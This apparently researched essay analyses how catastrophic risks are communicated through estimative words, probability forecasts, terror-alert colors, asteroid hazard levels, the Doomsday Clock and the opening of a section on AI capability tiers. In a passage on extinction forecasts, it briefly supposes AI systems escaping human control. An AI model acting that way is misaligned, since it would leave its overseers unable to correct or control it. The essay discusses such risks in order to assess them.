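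Forecasts made in words can be scored if everyone knows which number each word stands for. In a later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes translated 2,013 forecasts from words such as "likely" into numbers. The analysts were again very well calibrated but underconfident.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

The case for attaching numbers to these words goes back to Sherman Kent, an American intelligence officer who helped write the US government's National Intelligence Estimates. In March 1951, one of these estimates described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". A few days later, Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), a State Department official asked him what odds he and his colleagues had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, because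 he and his staff had understood something much lower.

Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence. One had been thinking of odds of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest were in between. They had agreed on the wording but not on the odds, and the vague phrase had hidden the disagreement from them as well as from their readers.

Kent did not want to replace words with numbers. He wanted a few words with fixed numerical meanings. He and a colleague first tried 11 phrases and then decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. They settled on five:

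| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The chart has nothing between "almost certainly not", which goes down to about 2%, and "impossibility". It wasn't designed for the risks that make up most lists of global catastrophes.

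Kent wanted analysts to call events whose odds nobody could estimate "possible," with no "just" or "distinctly" in front. Analysts could then tell officials that something important might happen and that they should plan for it, without pretending to know the odds. He warned that this would work only if analysts used the word sparingly, because a reader who sees too many unimportant possibilities will ignore the important ones.

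Kent called his opponents "poets". They thought that fixed meanings gave language a "bogus precision", and that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent admitted there was truth in the second point, and later experiments on how people read the IPCC's terms support it.

### The charge of false precision

The objection persists in a widely used textbook on intelligence, quoted by Friedman and colleagues, which asks what the difference is between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance except greater conviction. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that it avoided exact numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

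Friedman and colleagues reply that people can only find out how much precision is justified by testing it, and in their data rounding made the forecasts less accurate. They also argue that nobody can sensibly support a risky policy without believing that its chance of success is high enough. An analyst who leaves out the probability still makes that judgment, and others have to guess what it was. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. Their written report gave the plan "a fair chance of success", which President Kennedy took as favorable.

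The textbook's point holds in the middle of the scale. If the true chance is 60%, a forecaster who says 65% can expect a Brier score only 1% worse than one who says 60%. But if the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 10% can expect a score about 82% worse than one who says 1%. The difference between neighboring numbers matters most near 0% and 100%, where the estimates for catastrophes are.

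Jeffrey Friedman, the lead researcher on the rounding test, extends the argument in his book *War and Chance* (2019), where he disputes the idea that judgments about international politics are too subjective to be useful. He wants analysts to give single numbers, such as 75%, instead of ranges such as 70–85%. The CIA's reviewer of the book considers this more radical than what nearly all other supporters of numbers want. The rounding test supports using single numbers mainly for the best forecasters. Rounding every forecast between 72% and 85% to the middle of that range, which is about as wide as 70–85%, worsened superforecasters' scores by 16.2% on average but all forecasters' scores by only 4.3%.

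Another worry is that exact numbers distort the thinking of people who use them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. People who received numbers were generally less willing to support risky actions, contrary to the common view that numbers make decision makers reckless. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor forecasters. So an agency that starts asking for numbers should probably also train its analysts and score their forecasts.

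Forecasters can also avoid false precision by stating how firm an estimate is. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, objects to showing doubt by rounding, because "10%" might mean exactly 10% or something close to it, and "roughly" leaves the margin unclear. He recommends stating an estimate's *resilience*, which is how little it would be likely to change with more evidence. A forecaster might write, "3%, but I could easily move to 1% or 8% after another week of research."

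Lewis says that rounding percentages to the nearest 10% loses half the information. That is true if information means digits, since about 10 possible answers remain out of 100, but the loss of accuracy is usually much smaller. For a catastrophe, though, this rounding is worse than Lewis's figure suggests, because 3% becomes 0%. A drawback of his suggestion is that a forecaster who was sure of the 3% and one who was very unsure would receive the same score, so scoring the 3% wouldn't show whether their statements about resilience were honest.

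### Ord's estimates

The best-known numbers for events that nobody can score in time come from the philosopher Toby Ord. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he estimated the chance of an *existential catastrophe* in the next hundred years. By this he meant human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilization from which people never recover. His figures included the following:

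| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| All causes, including others | 1 in 6 |

The figures for natural disasters are based on the geological and astronomical record, while the others are Ord's own judgment. He asked readers to treat them as the right order of magnitude and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. So "1 in 10" means roughly 3% to 30%, and "1 in 6" means roughly 6% to 50%.

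The warning shows which of his comparisons are reliable. In the table, AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. If the figure for AI were three times too high and the one for nuclear war three times too low, AI would still be about 11 times as dangerous. The same errors would reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics, which are only a factor of three apart. A reader who saw a ranked list without the numbers couldn't tell which comparison was more reliable.

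But Ord's factor of three is only his own judgment of how reliable his estimates are. Other people's estimates of the risk from AI differ from his by far more than that.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest study of these disagreements in 2022. According to Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, it asked 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts to estimate the chance of various catastrophes by 2100. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their reasons in teams, read other teams' arguments and updated their estimates, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. The study was called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament because it also aimed to test whether argument would bring the two groups together.

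The median answers were these:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The organizers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The groups' forecasts differed by a factor of about two for the smaller catastrophe and six or seven for extinction.

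Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Few participants changed their minds much, even though they had read each other's reasons and could earn money by persuading others. Ignorance of the other side's arguments is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement.

To find out what the disagreement was about, the organizers then brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views of AI for a project published in 2024. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither side moved much during the project. The participants expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Most of the disagreement was about what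 would happen after 2030.

In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and more accurate forecasters did not have noticeably higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Because the experts had considered this almost four times as probable, the result supports their view of the speed of AI progress over the superforecasters' view. It is much weaker evidence about whether a capable AI system would kill everyone.

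These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that skill on ordinary questions carries over to estimates of extinction.

Scoring can't settle the extinction estimates directly either. If humanity survives until 2100, the 0.4% forecast will have a better Brier score than the 3% forecast by about 0.0009, and a forecast of 0% will score best. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare them. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore always say 0%, however worried they were. This incentive pushes forecasts down, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor thought the infinite penalty might lead unsure forecasters to lean upward. Any prize for extinction forecasts has to depend on something else, such as the short-term questions or other people's judgment of the arguments.

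### Percentages or "1 in X"

The institute also tested, with members of the public, whether the way it asked the question changed the answer. When people gave a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was a few percent. When people instead completed the phrase "1 in X" and saw the odds of some very rare events for comparison, the median fell below one in a million. The two medians differed by a factor of more than ten thousand.

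Probably neither group had a settled belief that it simply translated into the requested format. Someone who thinks extinction is very improbable and has to type a percentage will probably choose a small whole number, such as 1 or 5. The same person, after seeing the odds of an event like a lightning strike, may look for a number of about that size. The examples may correct a misunderstanding about how small 1% is, or they may just suggest an answer. The percentage group saw no such examples, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the "1 in X" wording.

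Surveys of the public are therefore a poor source for the probability of extinction. Few people have practice with chances this small, and the median can look precise even when the answers depend mostly on the format of the question. The public's estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 may have the same weakness, although that event is much more likely than extinction. It would be safer to ask people which of two threats they consider more likely, and to check that the order is the same in both formats.

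The result doesn't show that expert estimates are equally unstable. The superforecasters spent months on their answers, and their 0.4% figure shows that many of them were willing to go below 1%. Still, organizers could easily ask half of an expert panel for percentages and the other half for odds, and publish both medians. If the medians were close, readers would have more reason to trust them.

### How expert bodies chose

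Official assessments of global catastrophe differ in how much they rely on numbers like these. The US National Academies' 2023 report on nuclear risk discussed what past events, expert judgment and formal models can each contribute, and gave no overall probability of nuclear war. That was defensible for a study of methods, but it leaves readers without a figure for comparing nuclear war with other dangers.

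RAND, an American research organization, combined frequencies with description in its 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* for the US Department of Homeland Security. The report covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. It gave frequencies for impacts and eruptions, which have left a physical record. For AI, it relied on description and discussed how uncertain the evidence was. Matching the format to the evidence for each threat is close to what the IPCC guidance recommends, but it makes the threats with the weakest evidence, including some of the most worrying, the hardest to compare with the others.

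The most recent attempt is the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which presented its report in Berlin in October 2026. The commissioners sorted hundreds of threats into a pyramid with four categories. According to Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*, the top category, threats that could lead to human extinction by 2100, contains only the malicious use of AI, including to develop bioweapons, and nuclear conflict followed by famine. Below it are 15 "major catastrophic threats", such as climate change, natural pandemics and obesity.

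Natalia Kanem, who co-chairs the commission, said at the launch that the two threats at the top carry a "non-zero risk of human extinction". This is close to Kent's bare "possible". Taken literally, it means only that the probability is above zero, which no evidence could refute. Anderson reports that the commissioners left out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which could also cause human extinction in theory, because they judged them too unlikely to matter before 2100. Those risks are not zero either, so the commissioners must have had some minimum probability in mind, at least roughly, and a reader who wants to challenge the list needs to know what it was.

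With no past cases to model, the commission turned to expert opinion and published the 2022 tournament's estimates for extinction by AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from specialists. Quoting both was better than quoting an average. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that the commissioners acknowledged "wide divergence" among forecasters about AI. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes an editorial in The Lancet that described the likelihood of both dangers as low. Because the commission published both estimates, readers can see that "low" covers both 0.4% and 3%.

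The forecasts have two weaknesses. As Anderson reports them, they are for extinction by AI, which is broader than malicious use and could include systems escaping human control without anyone intending harm. They were also four years old when the commission published them, and the forecasters had since turned out to be too conservative about AI progress. The same people might now give higher estimates, or they might think that faster progress doesn't make extinction more likely.

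Medians also leave out people at the extremes. Anderson mentions Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and wrote in September 2026 that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years. His estimate is over three times the specialists' median, which was for a much longer period. It is also clearer than the 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in 2025 of things going "really, really badly" with AI, because Hubinger defined an event and a deadline. Amodei's figure sounds as exact, but it has neither, so nobody could say in 2035 whether the outcome he described had happened.

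The commission's most precise number may be the hardest to interpret: an estimate, reported by CNN, that malicious AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100. That is roughly 20 times the loss Kanem attributed to COVID-19. The commissioners conceded that the AI estimate is theoretical, because "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has happened, while their estimates for obesity rest on more data. The total could reflect a small chance of losing almost everyone or a large chance of a much smaller disaster, and governments would prepare differently for each. Readers would need the probability and number of deaths the commissioners assumed for each outcome to tell these apart.

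## Public scales in use: terror colors, asteroid ratings and the Doomsday Clock

The Lancet commissioners sorted their threats once, but people who run a public scale for years have to keep deciding when to raise or lower it, and their audience remembers how earlier warnings turned out. The US government ran a color scale for terrorism from 2002 to 2011. Astronomers rate asteroids by level, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets the Doomsday Clock. Most terrorist attacks and asteroid impacts would not be global catastrophes, but anyone who maintains a scale for global catastrophes will face many of the same difficulties.

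### What the terror colors meant

President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. His order, the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002), lists five colors and suggests measures for each:

| Color | Risk of attack | Some suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Train staff and rehearse plans |
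| Blue | General | Check communications with emergency command posts |
| Yellow | Significant | Watch critical locations more closely |
| Orange | High | Take extra precautions at public events or cancel them |
| Red | Severe | Close public and government buildings, restrict transport |

Federal agencies had to use the system and write their own detailed measures. For states, cities and companies it was voluntary.

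The color definitions were nearly circular, since orange meant a "high" risk and "high" had no definition. The directive also defined risk as both the probability and the gravity of an attack, so orange could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely huge one. *Color Bind* (2007), by the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen, reports that the American Psychological Association raised both problems within weeks and suggested rating probability and severity separately, so that yellow might mean a "low probability of a high-severity event".

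Under the directive, officials chose a color by "qualitative assessment, not quantitative calculation". They considered how credible, well corroborated and specific the intelligence was, and how grave the consequences could be. Avoiding a percentage was reasonable, because fragmentary intelligence about a plot seldom supports one. But the directive never stated how credible or specific the intelligence had to be for each color. A US government plan from January 2001 had described the kinds of intelligence that would trigger each of its alert levels, so officials could have published criteria without probabilities.

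### Stuck between yellow and orange

Officials used almost only two of the five colors, yellow and orange. The level never went below yellow in the system's nine years, according to a timeline from the broadcaster KION. It reached red once, in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain to the United States, after the discovery of a plot to blow up airliners. Officials lowered it to orange three days later. The Associated Press (2009) reported that the level had not changed since.

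Bush's directive made green hard to use because it reserved green for a low risk of attack but also declared that the country would "remain at risk for the foreseeable future". Red was hard to use because it could mean closing public buildings. In February 2003, with the invasion of Iraq approaching, officials lowered the level from orange to yellow for a reason unrelated to the current threat. They wanted to be able to raise it again when the war began without reaching red, which an anonymous official told reporters "could create a real panic".

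Officials also risked more by lowering the level than by leaving it alone, because they would have to explain lowering it just before an attack but not keeping it at yellow unnecessarily. A government task force reviewed the system, and its co-chair Fran Townsend presented the findings in the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). She described a level that goes up but "doesn't necessarily have a system for going down". One council member complained that New York and Washington had been in a "permanent orange" since 2001, which made the color less meaningful.

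The task force wanted blue to be the normal level. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe*, it also wanted any higher level to come down within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. Officials would then have had to defend staying at orange rather than returning to normal.

### Why people stopped responding

Shapiro and Cohen think the system's main task was to persuade people to take costly measures that Washington couldn't order. A police chief who pays officers overtime during an alert has to believe that a local attack is likely enough to justify the expense. The government could convince her by sharing the intelligence, or by earning enough trust that she would act on a color alone.

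They use Bayes's rule to show how trust affects the calculation. Here is an example with invented numbers. A police chief thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack somewhere in the country in a given month. She also thinks the government would issue an alert before 80% of attacks and in 2% of months without an attack. When an alert comes, her probability of an attack should rise to about 29%. If several alerts pass without an attack and she now thinks the government issues alerts in 20% of months without one, the same alert raises her probability only to about 4%.

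She cares more about her own city than about the country. If 50 cities are equally likely targets, the 29% becomes about 0.6% for hers, and the 4% becomes less than 0.1%. An alert that named her city and one other would put the chance at about 14% if she trusted the government. Narrowing an alert can therefore raise a reader's estimate as much as trust does, while a single national color lowers it by covering every city. In September 2002 officials raised the whole country to orange for the first time, so a sheriff in Nebraska saw the same color as a guard at an embassy. The Department of Homeland Security's *Chronology of Changes to the Homeland Security Advisory System* attributes the change to intelligence about attacks timed for the September 11 anniversary, including al Qaeda cells in South Asia that were collecting explosives to use against US facilities.

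People's responses roughly fit this arithmetic. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but took no such steps during later ones. In March 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current color. Surveys from the same period found that 57% thought the system gave useful information, but only 9% had changed their routines because of it. In two national exercises, agencies that knew a simulated red alert was coming were still unsure what to do during it.

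Unlike a hurricane warning, a terror alert can also prevent the event it warns about. If a terrorist calls off an attack because of an alert, the public sees nothing and counts another false alarm. Shapiro and Cohen call this a paradox, because successful alerts wear away the trust that later alerts depend on. Officials can't fix this just by claiming success, since they would have a reason to claim it whether or not the alert had worked. By mid-2007 the United States had raised its alert level to orange eight times, and none of those alerts had ended because police broke up a terrorist cell.

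Warnings about some catastrophes will look exaggerated if people act on them, as when a warning about a nuclear crisis makes leaders step back. A probability would have this problem as much as a color, unless the forecasters stated whether they were assuming that people would react to it.

### Did the alerts help the president?

By August 2004, 40% of Americans suspected that increases in the terror alert level were at least partly political. Shapiro and Cohen cite research by Robb Willer, who found that President Bush's approval in the weekly Gallup poll rose by an average of about 3 points after the level was raised. It rose by 2.75 points after major terror warnings of any kind, allowing for the economy and other events. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose, although the alerts were unrelated to the economy.

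Other findings conflict with this. A study reported by The State News (2004) found that public concern jumped after alerts but that Bush gained no lasting benefit. Raising the alert level helped him soon after the September 11 attacks, but later increases hurt him. Whitaker's 2012 dissertation, *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals*, found that warnings tended to come when approval was low and that news coverage of the administration became more positive after them. In his experiments, however, people's reactions to news of terrorist threats were unrelated to their approval of the president.

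If warnings tended to come when approval was unusually low, some of the later rise might have happened without them. Something else, such as bad news from abroad, could also have caused both the low approval and the warnings. The statistics are suggestive, but they can't show that officials raised the level to help the president. The best evidence of political pressure comes from Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, who said in 2005 that some people had been "really aggressive" about raising the level when his department saw little reason to.

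Ridge's remark also shows that officials disagreed about the level while the public saw one color. With published criteria, he could have justified refusing to raise the level, or proved to skeptics that an increase was warranted. Without them, neither critics nor officials could prove whether the level had been manipulated.

In 2003 the department adopted an internal rule that it would go to orange only on "credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil". In July 2005, after the London bombings, it raised the level for public transport, although Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, said there was "no specific, credible information" about an attack in the United States. A month later he lowered it, citing the lack of specific threats, which he had also acknowledged when the level was raised.

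### What replaced the colors

The 2009 task force split evenly over whether to keep colors or other levels, and its report gave both views. It agreed that police and other emergency services had learned to use the system reasonably well but the public had not. If the levels stayed, the task force wanted three instead of five. It also asked for published criteria, alerts limited to the regions or industries in danger, and an explanation to the public after each alert ended.

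In 2011 the government replaced the colors with the National Terrorism Advisory System. According to Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, each alert carries an expiration date, and the Secretary of Homeland Security has to announce any extension. The old scale had no such automatic way to lower the alert. But Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, found that the new system had issued no alerts since it began. Outsiders couldn't tell whether no threat had been serious enough or officials had become reluctant to issue warnings.

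Shapiro and Cohen had proposed keeping colors but attaching specific measures to them. The government would agree in advance with states and companies on measures such as doubling the guards at a chemical plant, and on how strong the intelligence must be to justify each one. A company asked to take an expensive step would know that the intelligence was strong without seeing it. France's Vigipirate plan was already similar. Each color required particular actions, such as replacing garbage bins with plastic bags.

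Tying each level to specific measures seems the best use of an ordinal scale when the evidence is secret. By setting a level, the government would be claiming that certain measures were worth taking, and anyone could check whether guards and garbage bins had changed. Companies could also judge over time whether the costly measures had been worthwhile, at least when the government later released its reasons. This is harder to do for threats such as engineered pandemics, because people have not yet agreed on the measures.

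### A level and a percentage for the same asteroid

The public received both a hazard level and a probability for asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile detected on December 27, 2024. The asteroid was 40 to 90 meters wide, and early calculations showed that it could hit Earth on December 22, 2032.

The *Torino scale* runs from 0, for no meaningful chance of a collision, to 10, for a certain collision that would devastate the planet. Astronomers derive the level from the probability of a collision and the energy it would release, which depends on the asteroid's mass and speed. The scale is a risk matrix with fixed numerical boundaries. The Jerusalem Post's *Asteroid 2024 YR4's impact risk increases to 3.1%, highest ever recorded* quotes the definition of level 3 as a "1% or greater chance of collision capable of localized destruction".

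The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, also follows a fixed rule, issuing a notice when an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth reaches 1% and another if the chance drops back below that level (IAWN, 2025). It issued its first notice for asteroid 2024 YR4 on January 29, 2025.

NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records most of what followed. Ashe News Daily reports two of the intermediate impact probabilities, 2.2% and 2.6%, and CBS News reports the final level.

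| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting Earth | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Just over 1% | 3 |
| First half of February | 2.2% to 2.6% | 3 |
| February 18 | 3.1% | 3 |
| February 19 | 1.5% | Still above the 1% line for level 3 |
| February 20 | 0.28% | Too low for level 3 |
| February 24 | 0.004% | 0 |

The 3.1% probability was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an asteroid of that size or larger. Six days later it had fallen to about 1 in 26,000.

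A good estimate of the chance of an asteroid impact can rise and then suddenly fall. Observations of an asteroid leave a range of places where it could be on a given day. Suppose these places form a strip 1.27 million kilometers long and are all equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide, so if it lies in the strip, the chance of a collision is about 1%. New observations shorten the strip. At 410,000 kilometers, with Earth still inside, the chance is 3.1%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. If the next observations shorten the strip so that it no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. Daily Sabah's *NASA estimates 3.1% chance of 'city killer' asteroid hitting Earth* reported that the odds were expected to edge up and then fall quickly to zero.

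Astronomers were right not to raise the number at once, even though a rise was expected. If the next observations will cut the strip in half, and Earth is equally likely to be in either half, the 3.1% will become either 6.2% or zero, and the average of those is still 3.1%.

### What each format told the public

The level stayed at 3 while the probability tripled. People who followed only the level learned that the asteroid deserved astronomers' attention, without a new alarm every few days, while those who followed only the percentages saw a steady run of increases. The Independent wrote that NASA had "upgraded" the likelihood. The level gave a calmer and arguably better impression of the first three weeks, because most of the increases came from the shrinking of the strip of possible positions. The official description of level 3 also says that new observations will most likely move the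 asteroid to level 0, which is what happened.

But the level could also have stayed the same through changes that would have mattered. Level 3 is defined with no upper limit short of near certainty, so an asteroid of this size with a 30% chance of hitting Earth would still be a 3. Governments would treat 1% and 30% very differently, so they needed the percentage.

The level also combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would cause, and a reader can't separate the two. The asteroid Apophis, which is about 350 meters wide, once reached level 4 (WTTW, 2025). Its chance of hitting Earth must have been lower than 2024 YR4's record 3.1%, so it had the higher level because it was bigger. The percentage carries no information about damage. 2024 YR4 was estimated to be 40 to 90 meters wide, and an asteroid's mass varies by a factor of about eleven over that range, but neither its level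 of 3 nor the 3.1% showed this. Both numbers also left out the more than 100 million people who lived in places the asteroid might hit, which a map did show.

*Asteroid 2024 YR4 reaches level 3 on the Torino Scale* (2025), from NASA's Center for Near Earth Object Studies, gives a more than 1% chance of impact and an almost 99% chance of a miss in the same sentence. People think only about the collision after reading "a small probability", but are less likely to do so when they see both numbers.

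The asteroid warnings did much better than the terror colors on honesty, disagreement and accountability. Separate groups, including NASA's center and one at the European Space Agency, calculated the probability from measurements and the laws of motion, so a serious disagreement would have been visible. Outsiders could repeat the calculation using observations that telescopes send to a shared database. The level came down as soon as the numbers did, because nobody had to take responsibility for lowering it.

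The collapse of the 3.1% estimate doesn't prove that it was right, because one miss is almost no evidence about calibration. According to The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?*, this was the only one of more than 37,000 known near-Earth asteroids with an impact chance above 1 in 1,000. Astronomers can rely on physics in place of a track record, but forecasters of nuclear war can't, and new evidence won't settle their question in six days.

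### How the Bulletin sets the Clock

For the Doomsday Clock's first 26 years, Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, decided where to put the hands after talking to other scientists. After he died in 1973, the job passed to the Science and Security Board. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, Rachel Bronson, who then ran the Bulletin, explained that board members judge whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in previous years, rather than feeding data into a computer to produce the time.

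The Bulletin publishes the outcome without a record of how members differed. The January 2026 statement contains no vote count or dissenting opinion. In a press release reprinted as ZNetwork's *Failure of Leadership* (2026), four board members comment on their own fields of nuclear weapons, AI, climate and biology, and all four describe a worsening world. If 10 of the 18 members had wanted to leave the hands at 89 seconds and the others had wanted 80, the published statement could have been the same.

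Board members also have two jobs that can conflict. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* lists setting the Clock as their first responsibility and representing the organization to the media as their second. Someone who has to explain the Clock on television has a reason to prefer a setting that is easy to explain. Members may not act on that reason, but a published vote would make it easier to trust that they don't.

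### From minutes to seconds

The Clock started at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, and for most of its history the board moved it by whole minutes. In 2020 the board moved it from two minutes to 100 seconds, and has counted in seconds since. One reason is probably that, from two minutes, the board could move only one whole minute closer without reaching midnight.

Seconds look more precise than minutes, but the board has no more evidence for them. In 2025 it moved the Clock by one second, from 90 to 89. Even the superforecasters, who had made hundreds of scored forecasts, could reliably use only about 11 levels of probability. If the seconds were never a measurement and a small move just means "slightly worse", as the Bulletin can fairly argue, then it could use those words and leave out the number. This reading agrees with Lawrence Krauss's view that only the direction matters.

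Comparisons between distant years are even harder to defend. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, the Clock stood at seven minutes, much further from midnight than today. The Bulletin usually explains this by saying that the Clock doesn't follow day-to-day events. The Clock also covers more dangers now than it did then. Bronson says that the Bulletin did not formally consider climate change before 2007, and adding dangers can move the Clock closer to midnight even if each single danger stays the same. So using the Clock to claim that 2026 is more dangerous than 1962 means comparing a broader measure with a narrower one.

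### What could prove a setting wrong

Neither war nor peace in 2026 could prove the setting of 85 seconds to midnight wrong. Only a catastrophe in a year when the hands are far from midnight, as they were in the early 1990s after the Cold War, could embarrass the board. A board worried about its reputation would therefore be safer setting the clock too close to midnight, much as homeland security officials were safer with a yellow alert.

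Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the closest the Clock has come to a test. The board left the hands at 100 seconds to midnight, and Bronson explained that it had already taken the growing tensions into account in 2021. She may well have been right, but 100 seconds had no stated meaning, so nobody could check whether it had included a major war in Europe. The board could have given the same explanation for almost any setting. Forecasters who had given an invasion a 20% chance couldn't have claimed afterwards that they had already accounted for it.

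The 2026 statement raises the same difficulty because it warns of an increased probability of catastrophe without giving numbers. Members could sign it whether they thought the yearly chance had gone from 1% to 1.01%, which would be almost no news, or from 1% to 5%, which would be an emergency. Sherman Kent's colleagues discovered this kind of disagreement in 1951 only because someone asked them for their odds.

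The reasons for the Clock's setting are much easier to check than the setting itself. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), the board cites 88 hours of fighting between India and Pakistan, the unknown fate of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and the lack of talks between nuclear powers. A critic can dispute any of these facts or argue that they matter less than the board thinks. The board also lists steps that would help move the hands back, such as a US–Russian agreement to keep to the limits of New START, the last major treaty on their long-range nuclear weapons. If leaders took those steps and the Clock still moved forward, the board would have to explain why, which is a weak form of accountability but more than the terror colors had.

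### An alarm or an assessment

The Bulletin mainly replies to such complaints that the Clock isn't meant to measure anything. Bronson calls it a symbol to remind people that the fate of the world is in their hands. The 2026 press release describes "a symbol that there is still time left to act". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) ended that year's statement by urging readers to get involved.

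Treating the Doomsday Clock as a symbol answers the charge of false precision, because a symbol isn't a forecast that can be badly calibrated. The Clock also reaches people a percentage wouldn't, since millions hear about it each January and few would read a survey of nuclear specialists. Some of those people also hear the board's yearly reasons for the setting.

But the Bulletin also presents the Clock as an assessment. It calls the Clock an "indicator of the world's vulnerability", has a board of experts set it, and announces each year whether the danger has grown. People who hear that scientists have moved the Clock will reasonably think the scientists have learned something new. If the Clock is only a call to act, the hands should be set wherever they get the most people to act, and the expert board is unnecessary. If it is an assessment, the Bulletin should give readers a way to tell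 a good setting from a bad one.

As a call to act, the Clock also lacks measures tied to its setting, which Shapiro and Cohen thought an alert needed most. A government that agreed with every word of the statement would do the same things whether the hands were at 89 seconds or 85, so the number adds only a sense of urgency, which may fade if the hands stay near midnight for decades.

The board could keep the Clock and add probabilities, like those astronomers gave the public in 2025. Each member could privately write down the chance of a defined event, such as nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people within the next ten years, and the Bulletin could publish the full distribution of estimates next to the Clock. Some members might refuse, arguing that nobody knows the chance, and the Bulletin could publish the number of refusals too.

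## AI Safety Levels and other capability tiers

AI developers have tried to create levels that commit them to act, whereas the Bulletin's board can move the Doomsday Clock without committing anybody to anything. When a model reaches a certain level of ability, the developer has to protect it better before releasing it or, in some cases, before training it further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have voluntary schemes of this kind.

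### What a tier grades

For an AI model to contribute to a deliberate pandemic, it would have to be able to help, somebody would have to try to use it that way, the safeguards would have to fail, and the attack would have to succeed. A capability threshold concerns only the first of these conditions, so these levels don't measure how likely a catastrophe is.

Suppose two companies are both sure that their models could help a science graduate make a dangerous virus. One estimates a 10% yearly chance of a serious attempt, a 5% chance that its safeguards fail, and a 20% chance that the attack then causes a catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year. The other company halves all three figures and gets 0.0125%. Their risk estimates differ by a factor of eight, but they can agree that both models have crossed the capability threshold and need the same protection.

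Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, which the US government uses for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Level 1 means ordinary laboratory precautions, and level 4 can mean full-body suits with their own air supply. Each level is a set of precautions and gives no probability that a microbe will escape. Biologists grade the microbes separately, in four "risk groups". A microbe's risk group doesn't have to match the laboratory's biosafety level, because the precautions also depend on the work. For example, growing a virus in bulk calls for more precautions than testing a blood sample for it.

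### From graded models to graded safeguards

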